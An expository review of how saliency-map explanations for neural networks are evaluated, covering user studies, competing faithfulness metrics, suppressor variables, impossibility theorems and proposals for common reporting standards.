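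Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps failed on the foxes because they show which regions the network relies on but not which features it uses there. If the map highlights the ear in both species, the user still doesn't know whether the network uses the ear's shape or its colour. They found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. This fits their explanation, but they compared only three tasks, which may differ in many other ways.

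The control map did not help on any task here, whereas in the study by Nguyen and colleagues it did about as well as Grad-CAM. The tasks probably explain the difference. A person can judge whether a label is right by looking at the photograph, without knowing anything about the network. To predict the network's output, a person has to know what the network uses, and highlighting the animal does not help if its output depends on the snow.

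*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) used the same distinction to sort 68 user studies of saliency maps. Maps helped less often in tasks about the image than in tasks about the AI. They usually helped with image tasks only when the AI was right, and with AI tasks only when it was wrong. Many studies found no effect or even harm. Properties of the method, such as the quality of its maps, had surprisingly little influence. If so, people's results with two methods will rarely differ clearly enough to show which metric ranked the methods correctly. But Müller did not exclude studies with small samples, so some may have missed real effects.

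In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared LIME, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation in a study of 166 participants, using ratings, tasks and mathematical metrics. According to Baer and colleagues, no method was best on all three kinds of evaluation.

### Finding faults in a model

Developers often want a map to reveal a fault, such as a network that recognises an animal by its background. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) reported an early test in which 50 people used saliency maps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to a network. They were right only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

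In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw pictures of dogs, the model's labels and maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. The median ratings with gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients maps were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model, and 2, 2 and 3 for a model that relied on the background.

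Participants rejected the other faulty models more firmly, but mainly because the labels were wrong. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people fail to identify defective models from maps. That conclusion seems slightly too harsh for the background fault, since two of the three medians fell by two points and most participants said the map did not highlight what they expected. Still, some of them would have recommended the model for sale.

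These participants could see that a dog's background was a strange thing to highlight. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked what happens when users don't know what to look for. They divided 200 people into two groups and warned only one about possible misleading signals in the training data. Without any explanation, the unwarned group gave both a sound model and a faulty one a median rating of 4 out of 5. With SmoothGrad, the medians were 4 for the sound model and 3 for the faulty one, whether or not people had been warned. The maps raised some doubt about the faulty model but did not lead people to reject it. Its median fell to 2 only among people who had been warned and used TCAV, a method that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names.

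A saliency map can also make a sound network look faulty. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to estimate age from hand X-rays, and in some of the training data a hospital tag identified the youngest group. Guided backpropagation highlighted the tag most clearly for a network that relied on it, with a similarity of 0.81 to the correct map. But it also highlighted the tag for a network that did not use it, with a similarity of 0.61 to the same map, so a developer looking for the tag could have wrongly rejected the second network.

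*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown spurious correlations. It proposes a score for how well an explanation method can do this, but a good score doesn't guarantee that a person looking at the map would notice the correlation. The faults planted in tests may also differ from those developers meet in practice, and *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) cautions that results from current tests might not transfer to real cases.

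### Can usefulness decide between metrics?

There are good reasons to judge maps by how well people perform with them. Users want a map to do something with, and a forward simulation study needs no reference map, because researchers can compare each participant's prediction with the model's actual output. Such a study can also reveal a failure that a faithfulness metric would miss. Colin and colleagues point out that a list of all the network's weights would be a completely faithful explanation, but nobody could use it.

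A map can help people without being faithful. For example, a method could mark the left corner of the picture whenever the network outputs "wolf" and the right corner whenever it outputs "husky". People who saw these maps during the test would soon predict every answer without learning anything about the snow. Colin and colleagues therefore hid the maps during the test.

Nguyen and colleagues found a milder effect. On unaltered ImageNet photographs, weighted by how often each kind occurs, the network alone was right 80.8% of the time, and people who saw its confidence score were right 84.8% of the time. People who saw any of the three kinds of heatmap were right about 87% to 89% of the time, including those who saw the control map, which ignores the classifier. Unfaithful maps can also raise trust. Baer and colleagues cite several studies in which incorrect explanations made people trust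 an AI more, although in others poor explanations lowered trust.

The task can also determine which map helps people more. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a variant called counterfactual simulation, in which people see an input with its explanation and predict what the model will do when the input changes. Suppose they see the dog detector $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at $(1,1)$ and read each score as the amount of output that would be lost by removing that feature. Occlusion's scores of 0 lead to the right prediction if the experimenter covers only the muzzle, while integrated gradients' scores of 0.5 lead to the right prediction if the experimenter covers the tail as well. The study's result would then depend on how many features are removed, just like the results of the removal tests it was supposed to judge.

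A user study can therefore validate a metric for a particular purpose. If higher-scoring maps reliably help participants do a task, a developer with similar users and the same task can rely on the metric instead of running another study. To establish this, researchers would need maps that differ widely in score but little in appearance, and a control map that ignores the model. A user study can't show that the maps are faithful. If people do no better with higher-scoring maps, the metric may still measure faithfulness, since more than half the participants in Baer and colleagues' experiment did not reach 80% accuracy even with maps that were correct by construction.

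## Can one test be called the correct one?

A metric can give the same ranking every time, and even predict how well people do at a task, without being the correct measure of faithfulness. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega argue that no metric is correct for every use, because the word "faithfulness" leaves open what a saliency map should be accurate about. Some researchers want a formal definition of the problem before anyone judges a method, and others combine many metrics instead of choosing one.

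### Three tests and four features

Shanklin and colleagues start from three well-known criteria. Infidelity treats a map $\phi$ as a forecast. The researcher changes the input $x$ by an amount $I$, drawn from a distribution of the researcher's choosing, and compares the change in the output $s$ with the change that the map predicts:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi \cdot I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\big)^2\Big].$$

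The product $\phi \cdot I$ is the sum of each feature's score times the amount subtracted from that feature. Lower infidelity is better.

The other two criteria use only a set $R$ of selected features, such as the two with the highest scores. Sufficiency keeps $R$ and removes everything else, while comprehensiveness removes $R$ and keeps everything else:

$$\mathrm{SUFF}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{R}), \qquad \mathrm{COMP}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}).$$

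A good set of selected features should keep the output high on its own, which gives a low sufficiency score, and removing it should lower the output, which gives a high comprehensiveness score.

The appendix has a model with four features, each either on or off. The output is 20 with all four on, 7 with only features 2 and 3 on, 6 with only 3 and 4, 5 with only 1 and 4, and 1 with only 1 and 2. Switching a feature on never lowers the output, so the model isn't especially strange.

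Suppose one map selects features 2 and 3 and another selects features 3 and 4. Their sufficiency scores are 20 − 7 = 13 and 20 − 6 = 14, and lower is better, so the first map does better on this test. Removing features 2 and 3 leaves 1 and 4 and lowers the output by 15. Removing features 3 and 4 leaves 1 and 2 and lowers the output by 19, so the second map does better on comprehensiveness.

A third map does best on infidelity. Switching off one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1, so a map with those scores has an infidelity of 0 if the researcher tests only single removals. Its top two features come last on both of the other criteria.

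| Map | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

All of these numbers are exact. There is no sampling error, so more data would not change the result.

Infidelity, too, is a different test for each choice of the changes $I$. For the dog detector $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at $(1, 1)$, the gradient has an infidelity of 0 if the changes remove one feature at a time, and integrated gradients has an infidelity of 0 if they remove both at once. The two tests that disagreed about the detector at the start are therefore both versions of infidelity, with different choices of $I$.

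### Three choices in every test

Shanklin and colleagues split any test of this kind into three choices. The researcher decides which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response from the model counts in the map's favour, and how to combine the results. In symbols, the faithfulness of an explanation $e$ is

$$\mathrm{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega)\big],$$

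where $\nu$ is the distribution of comparisons $\omega$, $\ell$ assesses the model's response to each one, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the assessments, usually by averaging them.

They rewrote eight published criteria in this form and proved that each version ranks all maps as the original does. For infidelity and faithfulness correlation, the scores have to match or follow the changes in output. A map does well on comprehensiveness, AOPC and PGI if disturbing its top features changes the output. It does well on sufficiency, insertion and PGU if the output is preserved when the top features are present or the other features are disturbed.

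Comprehensiveness and AOPC both give a higher score when the output falls, and both take an average, but comprehensiveness removes one set of features and AOPC removes a series of growing sets. PGI also uses growing sets, but it counts a change in either direction. If a map ranks a patch first and disturbing that patch raises the dog score by 0.3, AOPC counts −0.3 for this comparison and PGI counts 0.3. PGI is the better choice here for a developer who wants to find evidence against the class as well as for it.

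The scheme covers only the responses of one fixed model to altered inputs. It therefore excludes tests that retrain the model, such as ROAR, and randomisation tests, which replace the model's weights. It also excludes the pointing game, which doesn't use the model's output.

### Letting the use decide

According to Shanklin and colleagues, two tests can disagree because researchers have different concepts of faithfulness, because they share a concept but fill in its details differently, or because they measure the same quantity with different errors. Shanklin and colleagues think the second reason explains the conflicts among their eight criteria. All eight judge a map by the model's outputs, so they share a standard of accuracy. Each defines its own quantity exactly, so the conflicts can't come from errors in measuring a common one.

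Their best argument, which doesn't depend on those eight criteria, is that an array of scores can't be accurate by itself because it isn't a definite claim. A reader can take the scores as a forecast of what happens when pixels change, as a ranking, or as a way to select a set of pixels that is either sufficient or necessary for the prediction. Each reading is true or false of the model, but which one applies depends only on the map's purpose.

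The dog detector can recognize a dog from either the muzzle or the tail alone, so the muzzle scores 0 on both tests, which is the best possible score for sufficiency and the worst possible for comprehensiveness. Sufficiency is the right test for a developer who expects close-ups of muzzles, while comprehensiveness is the right test for one who expects photographs with the muzzle hidden.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) traced the tests used for language models to three assumptions. They argued that a yes-or-no standard of faithfulness may be unrealistically strict, and that researchers should measure degrees instead. In 2021 they called the faithfulness requirement "vague and incomplete" and proposed that an explanation should be faithful to the causal chain people read into it. Measuring degrees is sensible, but it doesn't settle which test to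 use, because infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness all measure degrees and still reverse each other's rankings.

A researcher who takes this position can look at the scores first and then choose a use that suits the favoured method. Stating the use in advance prevents this but may not settle every detail. When Shanklin and colleagues tried their approach on the notices that American lenders must send to rejected applicants, the setting supported some choices and left others open.

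Their claim that researchers share one concept of faithfulness is also weaker than it looks. They admit a test to the scheme only if it judges the map by the model's outputs, so it isn't surprising that all eight do. If two networks give the same output for every input but compute it in different ways, every test in the scheme would give the same map the same score for both. Someone who wants a map to describe the internal computation would therefore reject all eight tests, whatever comparisons the tests used.

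### Defining the problem first

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, object to the order in which the field works. The inventors of popular saliency methods specified an algorithm but no problem for it to solve, so nobody can say when its answer is wrong. Haufe and colleagues want researchers to find out what users need to know, state that as a mathematical problem, and then design a method to solve it. Researchers would next analyze the method theoretically and test it on data with known answers, and would assess secondary qualities such as robustness last.

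Their main evidence is a kind of feature that statisticians call a suppressor variable. Suppose a model has to predict a target $z$ from two features,

$$x_1 = z + d, \qquad x_2 = d,$$

where $d$ is a disturbance unrelated to $z$. The model $f = x_1 - x_2$ recovers $z$ exactly. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model may need the patient's age to correct the reading, although age alone reveals nothing about the disease.

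Suppose $z$ is −1 or 1 and $d$ is −2, 0 or 2, with every combination equally likely. The best possible accuracy in guessing $z$ is one half from $x_2$ alone and two thirds from $x_1$ alone. It is no higher for $x_1$ because the values −1 and 1 occur equally often in both classes. The model is always right when it has both features.

When $z = 1$ and $d = 2$, the input is $(3, 2)$ and the output is 1. The gradient is $(1, -1)$. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give $(3, -2)$ if 0 is the replacement value. Every one of these maps gives $x_2$ a substantial score. Whether that is a mistake depends on the question:

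| Question | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Does the output change if only this feature changes? | yes | yes |
| Does the feature alone carry information about the target? | yes | no |
| Would changing the feature in the real world change the target? | no | no |

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) uses a nearly identical example and adopts the question in the middle row, so a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the target. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) built a benchmark on that definition, and many popular methods did poorly on it.

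Haufe and colleagues have a good practical reason for this choice, since people draw conclusions about the target from saliency maps. A radiologist may reject a sound model because the map highlights tissue unrelated to cancer. An auditor may see a high score for a person's sex and conclude that a hiring model discriminates, when the model may be using sex to remove its effect from another feature.

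They also point to a method called Pattern, which relates the output of a linear model to each feature separately. In the example, the covariance of the output is 1 with $x_1$ and 0 with $x_2$, so a map of these covariances is $(1, 0)$, which gives the suppressor $x_2$ a score of 0.

The Pattern map can never score better than the gradient on infidelity. If $x_1$ changes by $a$ and $x_2$ by $b$, the output changes by $a - b$. The gradient predicts exactly this, so its infidelity is 0 whatever changes the researcher chooses. The Pattern map predicts $a$, so its squared error is $b^2$. Haufe and colleagues would still reject the gradient for their purposes, because they ask about the model and the data together, while infidelity tests a map only against the model.

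Removal tests have a further problem with this example. Setting $x_2$ to 0 turns the input $(3, 2)$ into $(3, 0)$, which can't occur in the data because $z$ would have to be 3. The output jumps from 1 to 3, so a map that highlights $x_2$ scores well. If the disturbance itself fell from 2 to 0, both features would change, giving $(1, 0)$, and the output would stay at 1. Haufe and colleagues therefore question what it means to say that the model "uses" $x_2$.

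Haufe and colleagues call their criterion a necessary condition for the purposes they discuss, but it is too strict when features matter only in combination. Suppose the target is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins shows heads. Neither coin alone has any statistical association with the target, so neither may receive a nonzero score under the criterion, although the two together determine the target. A map of zeros also satisfies the criterion for every model. The criterion is a reasonable check for false alarms about single features, but not a general definition of a correct map.

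### Watermarks that carry information and watermarks that don't

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether saliency maps can separate informative features from uninformative ones in pictures. They trained convolutional networks on three versions of a set of 4,800 pictures each of cats and dogs. In the confounded version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so it helped to predict the class. In the balanced version, it appeared on half of each. In the third version, no training picture had the watermark.

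The networks trained on the confounded pictures learned to use the watermark. They separated the two classes better on confounded test pictures (area under the ROC curve of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) than on balanced ones (0.79).

Clark and colleagues then compared maps of the same test pictures with and without the watermark. They made the maps with deconvolution, integrated gradients, a gradient-based version of SHAP and two versions of LRP, and measured the average score in the watermark's area relative to the average over the whole picture. The presence of a watermark in the picture explained more than 45% of the variation in this ratio, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3%. Maps from networks trained without watermarks also highlighted the watermark.

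This casts doubt on a well-known 2019 result, in which researchers used LRP to conclude that a network recognised horses by a photographer's watermark. They may have been right about the network, but LRP would probably have highlighted a harmless watermark too.

Clark and colleagues conclude that the scores depend much more on conspicuous structures in the picture than on what the network has learned. This is a convincing warning about how people read maps, but it doesn't show that the maps are unfaithful. The networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse on watermarked pictures (0.87 on balanced pictures against 0.90 on clean ones), so the watermark affected their outputs and a faithful map could highlight it. The networks trained on balanced pictures may have used the watermarked pixels to cancel out the watermark, as the model above uses $x_2$. Clark and colleagues also dropped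 the signs of the scores, which may have hidden some differences between the networks.

### Combining the metrics

A researcher who trusts no single metric can compute many and combine them. LATEC averages each method's rank over its metrics and reports how widely the ranks vary. DeepFaith, a 2025 method, combines ten metrics in one framework for training an explainer. Averaging partly cancels out the random errors in individual metrics. It also makes it harder for a developer to make a favoured method win by choosing the one metric that suits it, and readers can see from a large spread that they shouldn't trust the average.

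However, averaging doesn't remove an error that all the metrics share. Suppose each metric's score is the true faithfulness of the map plus a shared bias and an independent random error. Averaging $m$ metrics reduces the variance of the random error to $1/m$ of its original value but leaves the bias unchanged. If ten removal tests all favor scattered dots, their average will consistently favor them too. Haufe and colleagues similarly object that most faithfulness metrics remove features and so have the same blind spot for suppressors as the methods they are supposed to judge.

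If the metrics measure different things, a map's average rank also depends on how many metrics of each kind the researcher includes. In the four-feature example, the map $(2, 4, 3, 1)$ ranks second, first and second, for an average of 1.67. The map $(2, 1, 4, 3)$ ranks third, second and first, for an average of 2. If the researcher adds two more metrics that rank the maps just as comprehensiveness does, the averages become 1.8 and 1.6, and the order reverses even though the maps and the model haven't changed.

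Using several metrics helps researchers see where the metrics disagree and discard a method that does badly on all of them. Averaging the metrics into a single score hides the fact that choosing which metrics to include also means choosing which question to test.

### What the theorems add

Two mathematical results show that no saliency map can answer every question about a complicated model. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) study methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. Completeness is the adding-up property of integrated gradients, and linearity means the map for a sum of two models is the sum of their maps. They prove that, for moderately rich classes of models such as neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves.

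An example with one feature shows why. Take an input of 1 and a reference of 0, and compare $f(x) = x$ with a model $g$ that rises from 0 to 2 at $x = 0.5$ and then falls, passing through 1 at $x = 1$. Completeness requires a score of 1 for both models, because both outputs are 0 at the reference and 1 at the input. But a small increase in the feature from 1 raises the output of $f$ and lowers the output of $g$. Suppose a user who sees the score is asked how the output responds to this increase, and answers "it rises" with probability $p$. The user is right about $f$ with probability $p$ and about $g$ with probability $1 - p$. These probabilities add up to 1 whatever rule the user follows, just as they would for someone who never saw the score.

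The adding-up test described at the beginning checks for the property that causes this failure. Integrated gradients passes it perfectly, but a user still can't tell from its attributions whether the output will rise or fall.

The theorem concerns the worst case. Someone who knows that the model is linear can rule out $g$ and work out the slope from the score. The gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it, and the gradient answers this local question correctly for both models. The theorem also doesn't show how often trained networks behave like $g$ near the inputs people care about. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task concretely and then running the model on the inputs that matter for it. Here, one extra run with the feature slightly increased would answer the question.

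Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, reach a related conclusion by a different route. They show that eight methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, all fit a simple model $g$ to the network $f$ around the input $x_0$:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\, \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi).$$

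Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the class of simple models (in this case linear), $\mathcal{Z}$ is the neighbourhood of altered inputs $\xi$, and $\ell$ measures the error. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood and the error measure. For example, SmoothGrad adds random noise to the features, while occlusion sets one feature at a time to 0.

Let $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ be the smallest worst-case error, over all inputs, that any simple model in $\mathcal{G}$ can achieve when approximating the model $f$. The no-free-lunch theorem of Han and colleagues states that an explanation's largest error is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ in some neighbourhood, however well it fits another. This follows because every simple model has an error of at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ at some input, and one can choose a neighbourhood that contains that input.

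For the dog detector, $d$ is 0.25 when the features range from 0 to 1 and the error is the absolute difference. The gradient at $(1, 1)$ corresponds to a constant output of 1, which is exact wherever the two features add up to at least 1 but off by 1 at $(0, 0)$.

If the network belongs to the simple class, $d$ is 0 and the theorem rules nothing out. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the bad neighbourhood matters in practice, since that neighbourhood may contain only inputs that never occur. Han and colleagues' framework doesn't cover Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT or guided backpropagation, because these methods don't fit a simple model in this way.

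They found the same dependence in an ordinary network with three hidden layers, which they trained to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country. They altered the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how much the prediction changed. When they set those features to 0, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added random noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. Each group did best when the test altered the input in much the same way as the methods in that group do.

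Han and colleagues suggest choosing a method that would recover the model exactly if the model were simple. For continuous data, this rule favours the gradient over integrated gradients and gradient times input, because the gradient returns the weights of a linear model. But the rule suits only someone who wants to know how sensitive the output is to each feature, rather than how much each feature contributed to it.

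A later result makes the dependence on assumptions explicit. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025) defines an explanation as informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the model could plausibly be. If a user knows only that the model is differentiable, its gradient at one point is not informative in this sense. The slope at one point doesn't limit the output a short distance away unless the user also knows how quickly the slope can change. The paper also derives conditions under which explanations become informative.

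None of these results rules out a correct test for a specific question. Once a researcher has chosen the neighbourhood and the error measure, Han and colleagues' formula defines the best linear explanation, and the researcher can measure how much worse any other linear explanation is.

### Measurement error or a different question?

To find out which kind of disagreement they have, researchers can ask whether the two tests would still disagree with unlimited samples, correct code and a removal procedure that works exactly as intended. If they would, the tests measure different things.

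| Disagreement | What would remove it | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP and exact Shapley values on a hand-written network | enough samples | measurement error |
| DeepLIFT in Captum before and after the correction | correct code | measurement error |
| Random scores beating Grad-CAM because scattered dots disrupt the network | removal without the disruption | measurement error |
| Sufficiency and comprehensiveness in the four-feature model | nothing | different question |
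| Removing one feature or both in the dog detector | nothing | different question |
| Gradient and Pattern for the suppressor | nothing | different question |

Better metrics and larger samples can settle only the disagreements in the first three rows. For the others, someone has to decide which of the two questions they want answered, and averaging the two results would not answer either one.

Replacement values can belong to either kind, and Shanklin and colleagues leave open which. If a researcher wants to know how a photograph differs from a black picture, black is the correct replacement by definition, and using a blur would test something else. If the researcher wants to know what the network would do if the dog's muzzle were hidden, black and blur both only approximate the real situation, so the difference between their results is at least partly error. The researcher can then photograph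 the same dogs with something in front of their muzzles and check which replacement gives an output closer to the network's output on those photographs.

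## What would a common evaluation standard need?

A common standard could be a benchmark, which is a fixed set of data, networks and metrics, or a procedure, which is a list of decisions that everyone has to make and report. It can't be a single metric if different uses call for different tests.

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, want explanation research to have benchmarks like ImageNet, which they credit with driving progress in computer vision. They cite a survey in which a third of about 300 papers proposing new explanation methods offered only anecdotal evidence that the methods worked. But nobody has a correct saliency map for an ordinary trained network, whereas ImageNet has a label for every photograph.

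A single metric can't suit both a developer who expects close-ups of muzzles and one who expects images where the muzzle is hidden. Several benchmarks exist, but a benchmark's ranking is weak evidence about networks and data unlike the ones used in it. A shared procedure for choosing a test is feasible now, provided it is strict enough that two teams with the same purpose would choose much the same test.

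### What the procedure has to fix

Each requirement in the table prevents a failure that researchers have already run into.

| Requirement | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| A stated claim that the map makes | Two tests reverse each other's rankings because they measure different things |
| A declared output, replacement value and feature size | A researcher picks the replacement value that favours one method |
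| A control method | A metric prefers random dots to Grad-CAM, and nobody notices |
| At least one case with a known answer | All the metrics in a study share a flaw, so their agreement misleads |
| Several datasets and architectures | A user picks Grad-CAM++ for a transformer because it did well on convolutional networks |
| Score distributions and significance tests | A stable average hides a ranking that is nearly random from image to image |
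| Evidence that the metric works | A metric ranks methods consistently but doesn't depend on the network |
| A stated range of validity | A user applies a ranking from photographs to point clouds |

A claim about a saliency map must be specific enough that a test could show it to be false. "These pixels mattered" is too vague. A testable claim would be that replacing the ten highest-scoring patches with the dataset mean lowers the raw "dog" score at least twice as much as replacing ten random patches. This claim specifies the output, the replacement value, the feature size and a control.

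Researchers have to declare these choices for the metric as well as for the saliency method. Integrated gradients may use a blurred reference image while the deletion test used to evaluate it replaces pixels with black. The mismatch could then cause a bad score, and readers can't tell unless they know both choices.

Significance tests need care when a study makes many comparisons. A study that compares 15 methods with a control on 14 metrics runs 210 tests. Even if no method were better than the control, about two of those tests would be significant at the 0.01 level by chance. Researchers can avoid this by naming the main comparison in advance or by using a stricter threshold. They should also report how often one method beats another, because an average may not show this.

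Not every user has to meet every requirement. Someone who recommends a method to others needs to test it on several datasets and architectures. A hospital that wants to explain one network needs to test the method only on that network and its own scans, but it can't then use those results to recommend the method to a hospital with a different network.

### Guidelines, a checklist and a new test

Gevaert and colleagues' four-step guidelines come closest to a full procedure, from choosing a control to comparing the best methods in pairs. Users who don't know which metrics suit their task can run a pilot study with many metrics and replacement values on a few images. They then keep the metrics that rank the methods consistently across images (a high Krippendorff's alpha) and correlate weakly with one another.

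The pilot study saves computing time, but it selects metrics for reliability and variety rather than validity. Complexity could pass easily because it ranks methods consistently and may correlate weakly with the faithfulness metrics, even though it doesn't use the network. The guidelines also don't include a case with a known answer, which would show that such a metric isn't valid.

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist instead. Authors state:

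- the model and the output they explain;
- what counts as a feature, and how they process the map for display;
- the reference image;
- how they represent absent features;
- the path or sampling design;
- which axioms the method satisfies;
- the number of samples, the random seeds and the approximation error;
- the result of a randomisation check;
- at least one metric of faithfulness and one of stability;
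- the known failures that could apply.

Sarpong and Commey illustrate the list with a report on integrated gradients for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The report lists the raw score of the predicted class as the output, a heavily blurred image as the reference, and 200 gradient steps. It also includes a check that the result is within 1% of a run with 2,000 steps. With these details, another researcher could largely reproduce the map.

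There is much less evidence for the map's quality. The example gives an insertion score of 0.74 but omits the score for random maps, the number of images and a description of the canvas on which the pixels appear, so a reader can't tell whether 0.74 is good. The checklist also lets authors choose the faithfulness metric, so they could compute several and report the most flattering one. It would work better if it also required a control's score on the same metric. Sarpong and Commey present the checklist as a proposal that the research community has not ratified.

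Sarpong and Commey recommend a software toolkit called Quantus for the computation. Shared code removes some accidental differences between studies, but the user still has to choose the metric and its settings. A bug in shared code also affects everyone who uses it, as the error in Captum's version of DeepLIFT could have.

Rawal and colleagues propose three principles for judging a metric, and a metric that satisfies them. First, a metric shouldn't always prefer the same explanation when the input changes. Second, it shouldn't always prefer the same explanation when the model changes. Third, an explanation's score shouldn't depend on how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs.

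The second principle rules out scoring maps against a fixed outline of the object, since the outline stays the same whichever network made the map. The third principle rules out most removal tests. It is less neutral than the second because some users want to know how a network responds to unusual inputs, for instance if a camera may develop dead pixels.

Their metric, AXE, avoids altered inputs altogether. Suppose an explanation of a diabetes prediction ranks glucose and body mass index highest. AXE ignores all the other features, finds the $k$ patients in the dataset with the most similar glucose and body mass index, and predicts the label that the model gave most of them. The score for a whole dataset is the share of correct predictions:

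$$\mathrm{AXE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_i = f(x_i)\big].$$

Here $N$ is the number of patients, $f(x_i)$ is the label the model gives patient $i$, and $\hat y_i$ is the label predicted from the similar patients. The bracket equals 1 if the two labels match and 0 otherwise.

Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on ten credit and criminal justice models built to hide discrimination. LIME and SHAP feed a model artificial inputs, so a dishonest developer can build a model that decides by sex on real loan applications but by a harmless feature on artificial ones. For each of the ten models, the researchers compared explanations that named the protected feature, such as sex or race, with explanations that named a harmless decoy.

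AXE scored the honest explanations higher than the decoys for all ten models, at 0.96 or more against 0.68 to 0.77. PGI, which disturbs the top-ranked features, failed for three models, and PGU, which disturbs the lowest-ranked ones, failed for seven. Both metrics rely on artificial inputs much as LIME and SHAP do, so the same disguise can fool them. PGI's passes were also less convincing than they look. On two of the models for COMPAS, the criminal justice dataset, it scored the honest explanation above the decoys, but it scored explanations that named other, irrelevant features more than ten times as high as the honest one.

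AXE also has a limitation, because it measures whether a feature predicts the model's output, not whether the model uses it. If postcode is closely correlated with race in the data, an explanation that names postcode scores almost as well as one that names race, even if the model never uses postcode. This case matters to an auditor looking for discrimination. The auditor can't tell from existing records which of two features the model uses if the two always vary together, so they have to change one and rerun the model, which the third principle discourages.

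Rawal and colleagues criticise older metrics for giving many different explanations the same score, but AXE does this too. It uses only the set of top features, so reversing every sign in an explanation doesn't change its score. Scores for single predictions are also coarse. In an example with five neighbours, four saliency methods scored 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 on one diabetes prediction, so each score differs from the next by just one of the five neighbouring patients.

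AXE is for tabular data and would be difficult to apply to photographs. The third column of a patient table means the same thing for every patient, but the pixel in row 100 and column 80 may show a muzzle in one photograph and sky in the next.

Rawal and colleagues also used OpenXAI, a benchmark that provides tabular datasets, models, saliency methods and metrics. For logistic regression, it uses the model's coefficients as the correct explanation of every prediction. Rawal and colleagues object that a local explanation should depend on the input. This holds for attribution but not for sensitivity. For the linear model $x_1 + 2x_2$, the coefficients correctly describe the sensitivity at every input. But at $(3, 1)$, $x_1$ contributes 3 and $x_2$ contributes 2, and the benchmark would mark a ranking by contribution as wrong because $x_2$ has the larger coefficient.

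The comparison on OpenXAI included random explanations as a control, and they ranked particularly well on PGI and PGU. A control is useful only if researchers act on such a result, for example by dropping the metric.

The table compares the guidelines, the checklist and AXE with the eight requirements.

| Requirement | Four-step guidelines | Reporting checklist | AXE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated claim | left to the user | partly, through the method's definitions | yes: the top features predict the output |
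| Output, replacement value, feature size | replacement value only | all three for the map, not for the metric | no replacement value needed |
| Control method | yes | no | in the study, not in the test |
| Known answer | no | no | in the study, not in the test |
| Several datasets and architectures | no, one use at a time | no | in the study, not in the test |
| Distributions and significance tests | yes | only for sampling error in the map | no |
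| Evidence that the metric works | reliability only | no | yes, on tabular data |
| Range of validity | the user's own case | known failures | tabular data |

The guidelines cover how to compare methods and the checklist covers how to describe the map, so the two complement each other well. A team that followed both would still lack a known correct answer to test against and evidence that its metric is valid.

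### What official documents require

In September 2025, ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, published a technical specification titled *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models*. It describes methods for making AI systems explainable and gives guidance on when to use them. It includes a clause on evaluating a system's "explainability component", but its stated scope is to describe methods, not to set a test that a saliency map has to pass.

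An ISO/IEC draft from March 2025 defines some of the terms such a test would need. In the draft, an explanation is behaviourally accurate if the outcomes it leads to match the system's actual decisions. This resembles forward simulation in user studies. A heatmap leads to no particular outcome until someone states what it is meant to show, so the definition can't replace the first requirement.

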